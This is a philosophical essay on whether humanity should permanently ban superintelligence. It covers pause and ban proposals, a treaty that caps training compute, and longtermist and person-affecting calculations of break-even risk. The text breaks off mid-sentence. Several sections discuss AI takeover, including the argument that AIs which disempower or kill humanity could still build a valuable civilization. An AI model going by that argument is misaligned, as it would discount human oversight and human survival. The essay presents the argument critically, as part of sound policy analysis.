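# Giving up superintelligence for good: the verdicts of longtermist and person-affecting ethics

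## What a permanent ban would mean, and whose interests count

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) pictured cheap superintelligent machines doing almost all human work, including scientific research, and speeding up progress in medicine, energy and most other fields. They also thought the transition would carry substantial risks, including human extinction. Many leading AI companies now say they aim to build superintelligence, and a growing number of scientists, politicians and campaigners want governments to stop them. Some want a temporary halt, while others propose that humanity give up superintelligence for good and make do with narrower tools.

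The losses from giving up superintelligence, and whether giving it up would be right, depend on how long the restriction lasts and whose lives are counted. People who argue about AI often leave both unstated.

### Pauses, conditional prohibitions and permanent bans

The mildest proposals specify a length in months. In 2023 Elon Musk, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Six months was a minimum, so even this proposal left the end date somewhat open.

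A prohibition can also last until certain conditions hold. The best-known example is the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), for which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, gathered signatures from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and many others. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence, not lifted before" scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. The words "not lifted before" imply that the ban could one day end. Both conditions are necessary for lifting it, but the signatories do not say whether they are sufficient, who would judge them, or by when.

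*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out what such a prohibition could look like as a treaty. MIRI has long warned that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that caps the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, tracks the specialised chips, and restricts research that leads towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want to postpone superintelligence until people can build it safely, which they think could take decades. In its *Summary* (2026) of the plan, MIRI describes a review conference every three years and says that the agreement would provide "breathing room", partly for research into the safe design of superhuman minds, which the funders of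 that research presumably hope to use.

The treaty that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want looks more like a permanent ban. The website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) carries *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Under Article XV, the treaty "shall be of unlimited duration". A state may leave on twelve months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips, and the remaining members may still act against it, by force as a last resort, if it tries to build superintelligence. Changing the treaty's purposes takes an amendment that no member rejects, so one government could keep the ban in place.

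Still, in treaty law "unlimited duration" means only that a treaty has no expiry date. According to the annotations, such treaties do end. In 2019 the United States withdrew from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles that it had signed with the Soviet Union in 1987. The preamble's stated aim is to prevent superintelligence "under present conditions", and under the commentary, governments remain free to negotiate separately over how AI development could eventually continue. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) reads Yudkowsky and Soares as favouring superintelligence eventually, after a presumably very long delay, with genetically enhanced humans helping the world through the transition.

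The calls of summer 2026 were for much less than a permanent ban. In July, more than 1,000 scientists at leading AI companies warned that AI development might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, according to a post by US senator Bernie Sanders quoted in NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026). In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slower pace. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "if slowing down bought us even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability, developers could use the time to greatly reduce the risk. He did not ask for a halt of that length, and added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the general direction of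 his proposal.

Amodei put the point more bluntly by November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed speed limits instead. Anthropic's first step was a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on improving later ones. The mathematician Olle Häggström found this close to worthless. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compared AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop the car, not just slow down.

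Senator Bernie Sanders called for "a permanent BAN on superintelligence" on 3 September 2026, and on 23 September he and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to that effect. The bill would pause advanced AI until a new federal department has set safety rules, and would separately ban superintelligence permanently. It is unlikely to pass Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

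Sanders and Casar have described what their bill would ban in two ways. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Their press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only systems that exceed human performance across most domains. The summary's definition is much broader because it includes AI no better than a capable human. Both versions also cover any AI able to disempower humanity. A system needs to meet only one of the two tests, so a superintelligence would be illegal even if engineers had shown it to be perfectly obedient.

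Yet Sanders's public objection is to a mind "capable of operating independently beyond our control", and Casar's is to AI too powerful for humans to control. Neither has publicly argued that a superintelligence known to be safe should stay illegal. A later Congress could also repeal the law.

Others who want a ban leave its length vague, or limit it. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, rejects pacing and calls for a worldwide prohibition in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. He points to a British bill that Alex Sobel MP introduced on 8 September 2026. In November Representative Yassamin Ansari urged Congress to ban superintelligence, according to the Common Dreams article *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who supports the Sanders bill, praised a ban as a good change "for the foreseeable future". Few of the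 people who draft and promote these measures appear to propose a ban meant to outlast the danger.

A permanent ban still deserves a verdict, because a conditional prohibition has the same effect if its conditions are never met, and a pause can become permanent. From here on, "pause" means a halt with an end date or with conditions that people expect to meet, and "permanent ban" means a halt that its makers intend never to lift.

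### Tool AI

Almost nobody in this debate wants to give up AI altogether. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, but says that "innovative" AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity. Tool AI here means AI that people keep narrow or under human direction, without general superhuman ability or goals of its own. A program that finds tumours in scans is one example. MIRI would permit narrow applications such as medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation, and inspectors could authorise specialised training runs for medical purposes.

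The boundary is less clear for general systems that work on human instructions, and how much the world gives up depends on where a government draws it. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using today's safe AI but would prohibit new training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic). They estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many. Under their rules, nobody could train a new model with that much computation, although better methods would make a model trained at the limit more capable than one trained with the same amount of computation today.

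### Whose gains and losses count

Even if we knew exactly what a ban would do to everyone who will ever live, we could still disagree about whether to have it. Bostrom separates a person-affecting perspective, which focuses on the interests of existing people, from an impersonal one, which extends to all the future generations that may or may not exist depending on our choices. Philosophers have more exact versions of both, and a small invented case shows how they differ.

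A village must choose one of three plans for its valley. Ada lives there now. Ben will be born in a few years whichever plan the village adopts. Carla will be born only under the third plan. The numbers represent each person's well-being from now on.

| | Ada | Ben | Carla | Ada alone | Ada and Ben | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 50 | 30 | never born | **50** | 80 | 80 |
| Plan 2 | 40 | 50 | never born | 40 | **90** | 90 |
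| Plan 3 | 35 | 45 | 60 | 35 | 80 | **140** |

Presentism is the view that only people alive at the time of choice count. A presentist considers only Ada and picks Plan 1. Necessitarianism is the view that the only people who count are those who will exist whichever option we choose, so a necessitarian also considers Ben and picks Plan 2. On the total view, an outcome is better the more total well-being it contains, whoever enjoys it. Carla's 60 counts like anyone else's, so Plan 3 is best, even though Ada and Ben would both be better off under Plan 2.

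Presentism and necessitarianism are person-affecting views, which hold that an outcome can be better only if it is better for particular people, so creating happy people is not in itself a gain. If the village rejects Plan 3, Carla never exists and so does not miss out. Defenders of the total view reply that Carla's life would be as real as Ada's once she was living it, and that ignoring her because she comes later seems arbitrary.

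Both views have implications that are hard to accept. On the total view, a vast population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one whose members all flourish, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. On the person-affecting side, if Carla's 60 were −60, a life of agony, a strict presentist or necessitarian would still have no reason on her account to avoid Plan 3. Most people find that unbelievable. Many defenders of person-affecting views therefore add an asymmetry, on which bad lives count against creating someone but good lives do not count in favour.

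Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter most, or among the most, in our choices now. People usually reach it by applying the total view to large numbers of future people. If Plan 3 also keeps the valley habitable for another 100 centuries, with 1,000 people in each century who have 60 units apiece, it adds 100 × 1,000 × 60 = 6,000,000 units, and the few units at stake for Ada and Ben no longer affect the ranking. But a person can hold either view without the other. Someone may accept the total view and doubt that anybody today can predictably influence events 100 centuries away. And someone who cares mainly about sparing later generations from tyranny, and not at all about how many people exist, can still be a longtermist.

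### The non-identity problem

Ben is an unusual character. For most large policies almost nobody is in his position, because large policies change who is born.

Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Anything that changes whom people meet, where they live or when they start a family soon changes who is born in the next generation, and those different people go on to have different children. Parfit, who named the non-identity problem and gave it its best-known treatment in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), asked how many of his readers could claim that they would have been born even if nobody had invented the railway or the motor car. The choice between building superintelligence and banning it would presumably affect people's work, incomes and lifespans at least as much as those inventions did.

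Suppose a woman is born in 2150 under a permanent ban and dies at 80 of a disease that superintelligence would have cured. Without the ban, her parents would almost certainly never have existed, and neither would she. So if her life was worth living, the ban did not make her worse off than she would otherwise have been. The same reasoning applies if the world builds superintelligence, survives, and becomes a harsher place. The people born into that world are not made worse off either, as long as their lives are worth living. And if superintelligence kills everyone, the generations who then never exist are not victims on a person-affecting view, because there is nobody to suffer the loss.

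Parfit took cases like these as evidence against the idea that a choice is bad only if it is bad for someone. He imagined a community that uses up its resources and lives slightly better for two centuries, after which people have a much lower quality of life for many centuries. Nobody is worse off than they would have been, yet the choice still seems wrong. Parfit proposed that when two outcomes contain the same number of people, the worse outcome is the one whose people are worse off, whoever they are. Presentists and necessitarians can reject that proposal, but then they have to either say that the community did nothing wrong to its descendants or find another reason to blame it.

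When the choice is whether to ban superintelligence permanently, necessitarianism counts almost the same few billion people as presentism. Everyone alive today, newborns included, exists with or without a ban, and some children born in the next few years would too. People born later would exist under only one of the two options, so necessitarianism excludes them. The total view still counts them, because it considers how many people there are and how well they live, not who they are.

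### Opposed on a ban, or only on delay?

Bostrom and colleagues split the value of superintelligence into two parts. They want life that began on Earth to reach its full potential "eventually", and they want progress to come "soon enough" for people now alive to share in it. A longtermist cares mostly about the first part and a presentist only about the second.

The two views can disagree sharply about a delay. Bostrom noted in 2003 that, on the impersonal view, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction, while his 2026 paper counts the losses to people who will die in the meantime. Even a presentist's reason to hurry depends on the alternatives. In *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's earlier book on the subject, the group's organiser remarks that anyone with a person-affecting view should become cautious again once some other technology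 offers a reasonable chance of very long life.

Under a permanent ban, unlike a delay, superintelligence never arrives, so it benefits neither people alive now nor future generations. A longtermist and a presentist might therefore both reject the ban, for unrelated reasons, unless tool AI can supply what each wants from superintelligence. They might also both accept it, if the risk of building superintelligence were high enough and never fell. It is therefore unclear whether longtermist and person-affecting views disagree about a permanent ban at all, or only about delay.

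## The longtermist view of a delay and of a permanent ban

On the total view, the sooner people can settle other stars, the more good lives there can be, and superintelligence might bring that forward by centuries. Longtermists who accept this view therefore have a reason to hurry. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost with each second of delay, but he put safety ahead of speed. Longtermists who want to slow AI down still rely on his argument for that priority. It supports a temporary delay, but it leads to nearly the opposite conclusion about a permanent ban.

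### Lives lost per second

Bostrom was writing about advanced technology and space settlement in general. He started from an estimate of roughly 10<sup>13</sup> stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He borrowed another estimate that a planet-sized computer running on the energy of one star could perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations per second. A human brain performs about 10<sup>17</sup>, possibly fewer. Each star could therefore support 10<sup>25</sup> simulated human minds, and the supercluster 10<sup>38</sup>. If each simulated person lives for about a century, a century's delay means the loss of 10<sup>38</sup> lives. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> lives per second, or 10<sup>29</sup> in Bostrom's round numbers.

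Readers who doubt that a simulated mind is a person can use Bostrom's lower estimate, which counts only biological humans. If ten billion of them could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10<sup>23</sup>, and each second of delay loses more than 10<sup>13</sup> potential lives, over 1,000 times the world's present population. Bostrom said that the exact numbers do not matter, only that they are huge.

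Both estimates assume the lives would be worth living. Bostrom thought this a modest assumption, since a civilization able to settle a supercluster could probably provide decent living conditions. The argument also works for non-utilitarians who value friendship, noble character or the appreciation of beauty, provided they think such goods add up across people and count the same whenever they occur. Nick Beckstead, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, added that the stakes need not depend on population size.

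### How much delay one percentage point is worth

Bostrom argued against the greatest possible haste, which the argument so far seems to favor, by comparing the loss from delay with the loss from never settling space at all.

Suppose a civilization could flourish for T years, all equally good. A delay of d years loses a share d/T of the value the civilization could achieve. If the delay lowers the risk of existential catastrophe by r, it saves a share r, so it is worthwhile if d is less than r × T. When T is a billion years and r is one percentage point, that limit is ten million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom wrote that a single percentage point is worth a delay of "over 10 million years". He concluded that utilitarians should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

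This calculation leaves out a further loss from delay, because the expansion of space keeps carrying galaxies out of our reach. The philosopher Toby Ord explains in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) that space expands at an accelerating rate, so light leaving Earth today can only ever reach galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years, which are fewer than 5% of those we can observe. The radius of this sphere shrinks by about one light year for each year we wait, as measured against the galaxies themselves. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so the yearly loss is about 3 ÷ 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion. Ord gives a rounder figure of one part in five billion in *The Precipice* (2020). He grants that we lose entire galaxies each year, but says that only the relative loss matters.

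Paul Christiano (2013) got a similar number in *Astronomical waste* with hardly any physics. He argued that because the universe is at least ten billion years old, its accessible value cannot be falling by more than about one part in ten billion a year. A process that destroyed one part in a million every year, for instance, would have left practically nothing by now. Ord's estimate is about twice Christiano's maximum, so the maximum is only a rough guide, but a factor of two hardly matters here.

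A shorter future matters much more. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill give several estimates of how long humanity's future could be in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). Humanity would have more than 200,000 years left if it lasted only as long as a typical mammal species, and perhaps a billion years before Earth becomes uninhabitable. Both figures assume we do not destroy ourselves first. If the risk of extinction stayed at 1% every century, civilization would last another 10,000 years on average.

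| Assumption about the future | Length or yearly loss | Delay worth one percentage point of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk stays at 1% per century | 10,000 years on average | 100 years |
| Humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal | 200,000 years | 2,000 years |
| Humanity lasts as long as a habitable Earth | 1 billion years | 10 million years |
| The reachable universe shrinks at Ord's rate | one part in 5 billion a year | 50 million years |

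Even in the top row, a ten-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. At Ord's rate, the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped to gain is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by even one part in a billion.

The value of reducing risk grows with the length of the future, but the loss from a delay does not. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* makes this point about efforts to bring progress forward. A year's delay loses about one year of flourishing, whether civilization lasts a million years or a billion, while a one-percentage-point reduction in risk is worth 1,000 times more if it lasts a billion.

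It is uncertain whether a delay would be a loss at all. *On the value of advancing progress* (Ord, 2024) shows that this depends on how humanity ends. If some outside event ends it on a fixed date, a year's delay means one year fewer at the highest quality of life we would have reached. But if humanity dies out soon after inventing some particular technology, a year's delay also postpones the end by a year, and people gain a year they would not otherwise have had. Ord says we know very little about which of these is closer to the truth.

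A pause also leaves people exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that superintelligence might have helped to remove. For a longtermist, this usually matters far more than the lost galaxies. If those dangers carry a 0.01% risk of extinction a year, the risk over a ten-year pause is about 0.1%. The expected loss is half a million times the loss from the expansion of space over the same ten years. A longtermist therefore has to compare the risk that a pause removes with the risks that continue during it, and can largely ignore the 10<sup>29</sup> lives per second.

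### When the delay never ends

By Bostrom's figures, lowering the risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of ten million years out of a billion, and lowering it by ten points justifies 100 million. A delay of the whole billion years would have to lower the risk by 100 points to be justified. So if nothing of value is possible without superintelligence, a permanent ban is worthwhile only when building superintelligence is certain to end in catastrophe.

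This is why Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. In 2003 he defined existential risk to include any outcome that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth. In a 2013 paper he listed permanent stagnation as one of four kinds of existential catastrophe. In this kind, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity (roughly, the most advanced technology that is physically feasible). People in such a world might live decently for a very long time, but on the total view the loss is nearly as great as in extinction, because almost all the good lives that could have existed never do.

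*Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed*, an essay from the effective altruism community, applies this idea to AI. In one scenario, misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours) destroys humanity this century, and the value of the future is zero. In another, people decide that advanced AI is too dangerous and never build it. They live on Earth for another 100,000 years about as well as we do now, until a supervolcano or an asteroid kills them. The essay puts the value of that future at perhaps 10<sup>−9</sup> of what was possible, and concludes that stagnation and extinction are losses of about the same size. It also argues that stagnation is a catastrophe in Ord's sense, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which can happen without extinction.

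The figure of 10<sup>−9</sup> is only an illustration, but it overstates the value of stagnation on Bostrom's numbers. Ten billion people over 100,000 years live a total of 10<sup>15</sup> years. His 10<sup>23</sup> biological people in the Virgo Supercluster would live 10<sup>32</sup> years over a billion years, which makes the ratio 10<sup>−17</sup>.

A larger problem is that the essay assumes a world without advanced AI would stagnate forever. It defines "advanced AI" as any system that can plan and act with strategic awareness, which is a much lower bar than superintelligence. A permanent ban on superintelligence alone may leave people with tools good enough to keep science advancing, and so avoid permanent stagnation.

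Some people also object to putting stagnation in the same category as extinction. *Existential risk is badly named*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that many more moral theories condemn extinction and collapse than condemn stagnation, and recommends discussing stagnation separately. This seems right for public argument, because most people would be startled to hear a peaceful and comfortable future on Earth called a catastrophe.

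Bostrom's rule of thumb for altruists, Maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Under this rule, the verdict on a permanent ban depends on whether stagnation counts as such a catastrophe, though a choice this important should not depend on a definition. If stagnation counts, and a permanent ban leads to it, the rule forbids the ban. If stagnation does not count, the rule may well recommend the ban, because the ban removes the risk from AI.

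*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, offers a way around the difficulty. It divides the effect of any action into a change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe and a change in how good the future is if people do avoid it. Write P for that chance and K for that value, with b for the baseline and x for the action. The total gain is then

(P<sub>x</sub> − P<sub>b</sub>) × K<sub>b</sub> + P<sub>x</sub> × (K<sub>x</sub> − K<sub>b</sub>).

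The paper's example is a strong world government that lowers the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to 0% but makes all of later civilization 5% less valuable. The lower risk contributes 0.01 × 1 and the lost value contributes 1 × (−0.05), so the total is −0.04. Maxipok favours the world government even though that government makes the future worse overall.

We can treat a ban in the same way. We leave stagnation off the list of catastrophes, but how we label it doesn't affect the results. Suppose that building superintelligence carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that a ban removes this risk but leaves people with only 1% of the value they could have had. The ban gains 0.20 from safety and loses 0.99 from the poorer future, for a total of −0.79. If people could have 90% of the value without superintelligence, the ban gains 0.20 and loses 0.10, for a total of 0.10, so it is worth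 having.

### The break-even risk

The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let a good outcome with superintelligence be worth 1. Under a permanent ban, people could reach a share f of that value, and they survive to reach it with probability s, so the ban is worth f × s, or fs for short. Let an AI catastrophe be worth a, which is 0 if nothing of value follows it. If p is the probability of catastrophe, then building superintelligence is worth

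(1 − p) × 1 + p × a = 1 − p(1 − a).

This is more than fs, so that building beats the ban, when

p < (1 − fs) / (1 − a).

The right-hand side is the break-even risk, above which a permanent ban is better than building superintelligence. Here are some values.

| Value of a permanent ban (fs) | Catastrophe as bad as success is good (a = −1) | Catastrophe worth nothing (a = 0) | Catastrophe worth half of success (a = 0.5) |
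|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (f = 0.01, s = 1) | 49.5% | **99%** | building always wins |
| 0.25 (f = 0.5, s = 0.5) | 37.5% | **75%** | building always wins |
| 0.81 (f = 0.9, s = 0.9) | 9.5% | **19%** | 38% |

Two people who both accept the total view and put the risk at 30% can therefore disagree about a permanent ban. If one of them thinks fs is 0.01, the risk would have to more than triple before a ban made sense to her. If the other thinks fs is 0.81, the risk is already high enough to justify a ban.

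In the middle column, only the product of f and s matters. A ban under which people could settle the galaxy (f = 0.9) is still a poor choice if they have only a one-in-ten chance of surviving long enough to do so, because fs is then 0.09 and the break-even risk is 91%. The longtermist case for a ban therefore requires both f and s to be high.

On the total view, f depends mostly on whether people could settle other stars without superintelligence, but also on what we value. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of 100 billion people at any time, all wonderfully happy, who have ended war and restored Earth to a natural paradise. The paper puts the number of star systems within reach at roughly 10<sup>22</sup>. Using Bostrom's figure of ten billion people around each star, those systems could hold 10<sup>32</sup> people at a time. If everyone is equally happy and both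 civilizations last equally long, then on the total view the utopia has only 10<sup>11</sup> ÷ 10<sup>32</sup>, or 10<sup>−21</sup>, of the value of the larger future.

A strict believer in the total view should therefore give up a guaranteed utopia for a gamble with a 0.1% chance of settling the reachable universe and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. Forethought's researchers report that this gamble goes against their common-sense intuition, however good the larger future might be. Most people would surely agree. In the formula's terms, this intuition amounts to believing that fs is greater than 0.001 when the ban leads to utopia.

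One can defend that intuition by holding that value has an upper limit, so each additional happy person adds less value as the population grows. A happy civilization of 100 billion might then be close to the limit. If so, f could be 0.9 or more even if nobody ever left the solar system, and a longtermist could support a permanent ban at a fairly modest level of risk.

*Beyond Existential Risk* raises several problems for this view. The limit has to be low enough for an ordinary utopia to come close to it, yet high enough that we are not close to it already. The value of what we do today would also depend on how many happy people have lived in ancient societies or on distant planets, which seems absurd. If there are very many such people, our contribution is small by comparison, so a limited scale gives roughly the same answers as an unlimited one. Suffering also seems to have no limit, since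 a hell ten times larger seems about ten times worse, even if a utopia ten times larger does not seem ten times better.

Because of these problems, it is risky to rely on the upper limit alone to argue for a permanent ban. Still, a longtermist who gives the upper limit some credence should be less sure than the 99% figure implies.

### Why a long pause may beat both

The formula compares building superintelligence with never building it. A longtermist can also delay building it, and the loss of galaxies would be trivial even if the delay lasted centuries.

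Suppose that building superintelligence now carries a 20% risk of a worthless outcome, and that a permanent ban is worth 0.01. Building now is worth 0.80, so it easily beats the ban. Now suppose that a pause of 100 years would lower the risk to 5%. There is a 2% chance that something else destroys humanity in the meantime, and a 5% chance that the pause hardens into a permanent ban. The pause is then worth

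0.98 × (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.01) ≈ 0.885,

which is better than either alternative. If the permanent ban were worth 0.81 instead of 0.01, the pause would be worth about 0.92, and would again beat both.

A break-even risk of 99% is not a reason to build superintelligence soon, because someone who thinks the risk is 20% can reject a permanent ban and still want to wait a century. MIRI expects that a safe design could take decades, and the wait it is asking for is easily acceptable on the total view.

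The result depends on what people do with the time. If a century of research lowered the risk only from 20% to 19%, the pause would be worth about 0.75, and building now would be better. The result also depends on whether the pause ends. With the original numbers, pausing is better only if the chance that the pause becomes permanent is below about 14%. *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* argues more generally that a moratorium raises the probability of stagnation, and for a longtermist this may be the most serious objection to a moratorium.

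A pause could also be worthwhile without reducing the risk that AI causes a catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects Bostrom's suggestion that likely futures are either very good or very bad. Different groups might divide up space and use their shares well or badly, and a dictator who controlled superintelligence might build almost any kind of society. International limits on AI could then give people more time to deliberate before they make irreversible decisions. Suppose a future without a catastrophe is worth 0.5 on average, and careful preparation would raise this to 0.55. If the risk of catastrophe stays at 20%, the expected value of building superintelligence rises from 0.40 to 0.44. Cutting the risk to 12% without the extra preparation would produce the same gain.

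### Would a world run by AI successors be worthless?

The 99% and 19% figures assume that an AI catastrophe is worth nothing. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett, who has argued against delaying AI for the sake of safety, thinks longtermists have no good reason to assume this.

Barnett compares an AI takeover with an asteroid. A large enough asteroid would destroy complex life on Earth, and no civilization would ever spread from here. AIs that killed or disempowered humanity could still go on to build a civilization and settle the galaxies. If those AIs have experiences or preferences that matter morally, then on the total view their lives count as much as ours. Barnett suspects that longtermists who treat a takeover as the loss of nearly everything are really favouring the human species, which utilitarians are not supposed to do. He thinks human extinction would be terrible for the people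 who died. He also accepts that there could be a consistent utilitarian case for delay if, for example, AIs would lack consciousness or would cause immense suffering, but he complains that people who want a delay rarely make that case.

He is right that an AI catastrophe is different from an empty universe, and many longtermists do move too quickly from one to the other. But there are good reasons to think *a* is well below 1. The AIs might not be conscious, or they might be conscious and spend nearly all their resources on goals that do little for anyone's well-being, including their own. *Beyond Existential Risk* discusses, without endorsing or rejecting, the hypothesis that the best uses of resources could be more than 1,000 times as good as almost all other likely uses. If that hypothesis is true, a civilization that was not trying to do good would probably achieve very little of the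 good that was possible.

Barnett replies that an AI civilization could just as well turn out far better than a human one, and that we should suspend judgement. However, the relevant comparison is with a future in which people have superintelligence and remain in control. Those people could also create enormous numbers of AI minds and try to make them happy. They might not, but it seems more likely that they would than that AIs which had just overthrown their makers would achieve the same by accident.

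Suppose, however, that Barnett is mostly right and that a is 0.9. A one-point reduction in risk is then worth a tenth as much, or five million years of delay at Ord's rate instead of 50 million. The lost galaxies are still no reason to hurry. The other dangers during a pause matter more. If they add a tenth of a percentage point of risk per decade, as in the earlier example, a ten-year pause that lowers AI risk by one point just breaks even when a is 0.9, and does more harm than good when a is higher.

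Even a small value of a can settle the case against a permanent ban. Whenever a is at least as large as fs, the break-even risk is at least 100%, so the total view favors building superintelligence however dangerous it is. Suppose a ban is worth 10<sup>−9</sup> of our potential, and a world run by AI successors is worth 1% of it. A believer in the total view should then prefer certain extinction caused by AI to a permanent ban. Few people will accept this, and some will take it as a reason to reject the total view.

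An AI catastrophe could also be worse than nothing. If the AIs created vast numbers of suffering minds, a would be negative. At a = −1, the break-even risk would fall to 49.5% in the table's first row and 9.5% in its last, and there is no obvious reason a couldn't be lower still. Anyone who counts the value of happy AI successors also has to subtract something for miserable ones, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either.

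### Can anyone predict effects over such spans?

Barnett also objects that nobody can predict what our choices will do over millions or billions of years. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel makes a similar objection in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*. He argues that we have no idea whether what we do now will look good or bad in a billion years, and that even if we could make a justified guess, the expected effect of any action available to us would be negligible. He still applauds longtermists' practical proposals for the next several hundred years.

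Nobody can predict how most actions, such as a change in the tax code, will affect the world a billion years from now. Extinction is an exception because it is permanent. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that particular values, institutions and distributions of power might also be locked in this century, especially if people hand control to AI, and that these could shape civilization indefinitely.

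This reply supports the claim that our choices have lasting effects more strongly than the claim that we can tell which effects are good. We can be confident that extinction would be permanent and still be unsure whether the people it prevented from existing would have had good lives.

A middle position is that our influence fades gradually. Suppose the expected difference that a choice makes to the world halves every 10,000 years. Its total over all future years then equals about 14,400 years at full strength, so lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth about 144 years of delay, far less than ten million. If the difference halves every 1,000 years, the figure is about 14 years, and the benefit of a ten-year pause that lowered the risk by one point would only slightly exceed the loss from delay, even ignoring other dangers during the pause. So a longtermist who takes the objection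 seriously can still favour a pause, but needs better evidence that it would make AI safer.

The objection also weakens the longtermist case against a permanent ban, because a ban forfeits nearly all of the cosmic endowment only if it lasts. Governments would have to enforce it for millions of years, and no law or treaty has lasted anywhere near that long. Suppose there is a 5% chance in each century that people lift the ban. It would then last 2,000 years on average, and at Ord's rate we would lose less than a millionth of the reachable universe in that time. A longtermist who expected this would worry much less about the ban's official length than about whether humanity could survive 2,000 years without superintelligence.

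## The case from people alive today for building superintelligence

A longtermist can wait centuries for superintelligence and lose almost nothing, but people alive today will be dead by then. If only their interests count, every year of delay means more deaths, and a permanent ban deprives them of everything that superintelligence could have done for them. Bostrom described this problem in 2003, in the same paper where he put safety ahead of speed on the total view. In the simplest of his 2026 models, people alive today can expect to live longer if someone builds superintelligence now than if nobody ever does, unless the chance that it kills them all is above 97%.

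### Speed against safety

The 2003 paper considers a person-affecting utilitarian who counts everyone who exists or will exist. For her, extinction is bad because it cuts lives short. Bostrom put the loss at about 40 years for each of the six billion people then alive, which he thought comparable in scale to world poverty, hunger and disease. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be like saving 60 million people, roughly the number who die worldwide each year.

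For people alive today, extinction may be more than one very large problem among several, because some of them might live long enough to benefit from the settlement of space if medicine learned to stop ageing in time. Bostrom thought it unreasonable to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs below about 1%, because forecasts of technology are so often wrong. With those breakthroughs, people might live for billions of years with greatly expanded minds, and even a 1% chance of that could matter more than the 40 years they would otherwise have. Bostrom was less sure how much vast resources would benefit any one person, since Bill Gates did not seem dramatically better off than people with far less money.

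People alive today could miss all this if a catastrophe killed everyone, or if they died of old age while waiting for the technology to become safe. A person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh these two risks. The 2003 paper did not determine which outweighs the other.

### Surgery and Russian roulette

Yudkowsky and Soares warn that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom replies that one could just as well say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". Some opponents also compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom objects that someone who declines to play is safe, whereas people would still be in danger if nobody built superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease.

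He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing risk of death each day. The operation might kill him at once, but if it succeeds he gains many years of better health. Whether he should have it, and when, depends on how dangerous it is, how long he would live without it, and whether a better surgeon will be available later.

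The simplest version of the model leaves out the better surgeon and compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07%. Someone with that risk every year would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, building it increases life expectancy when

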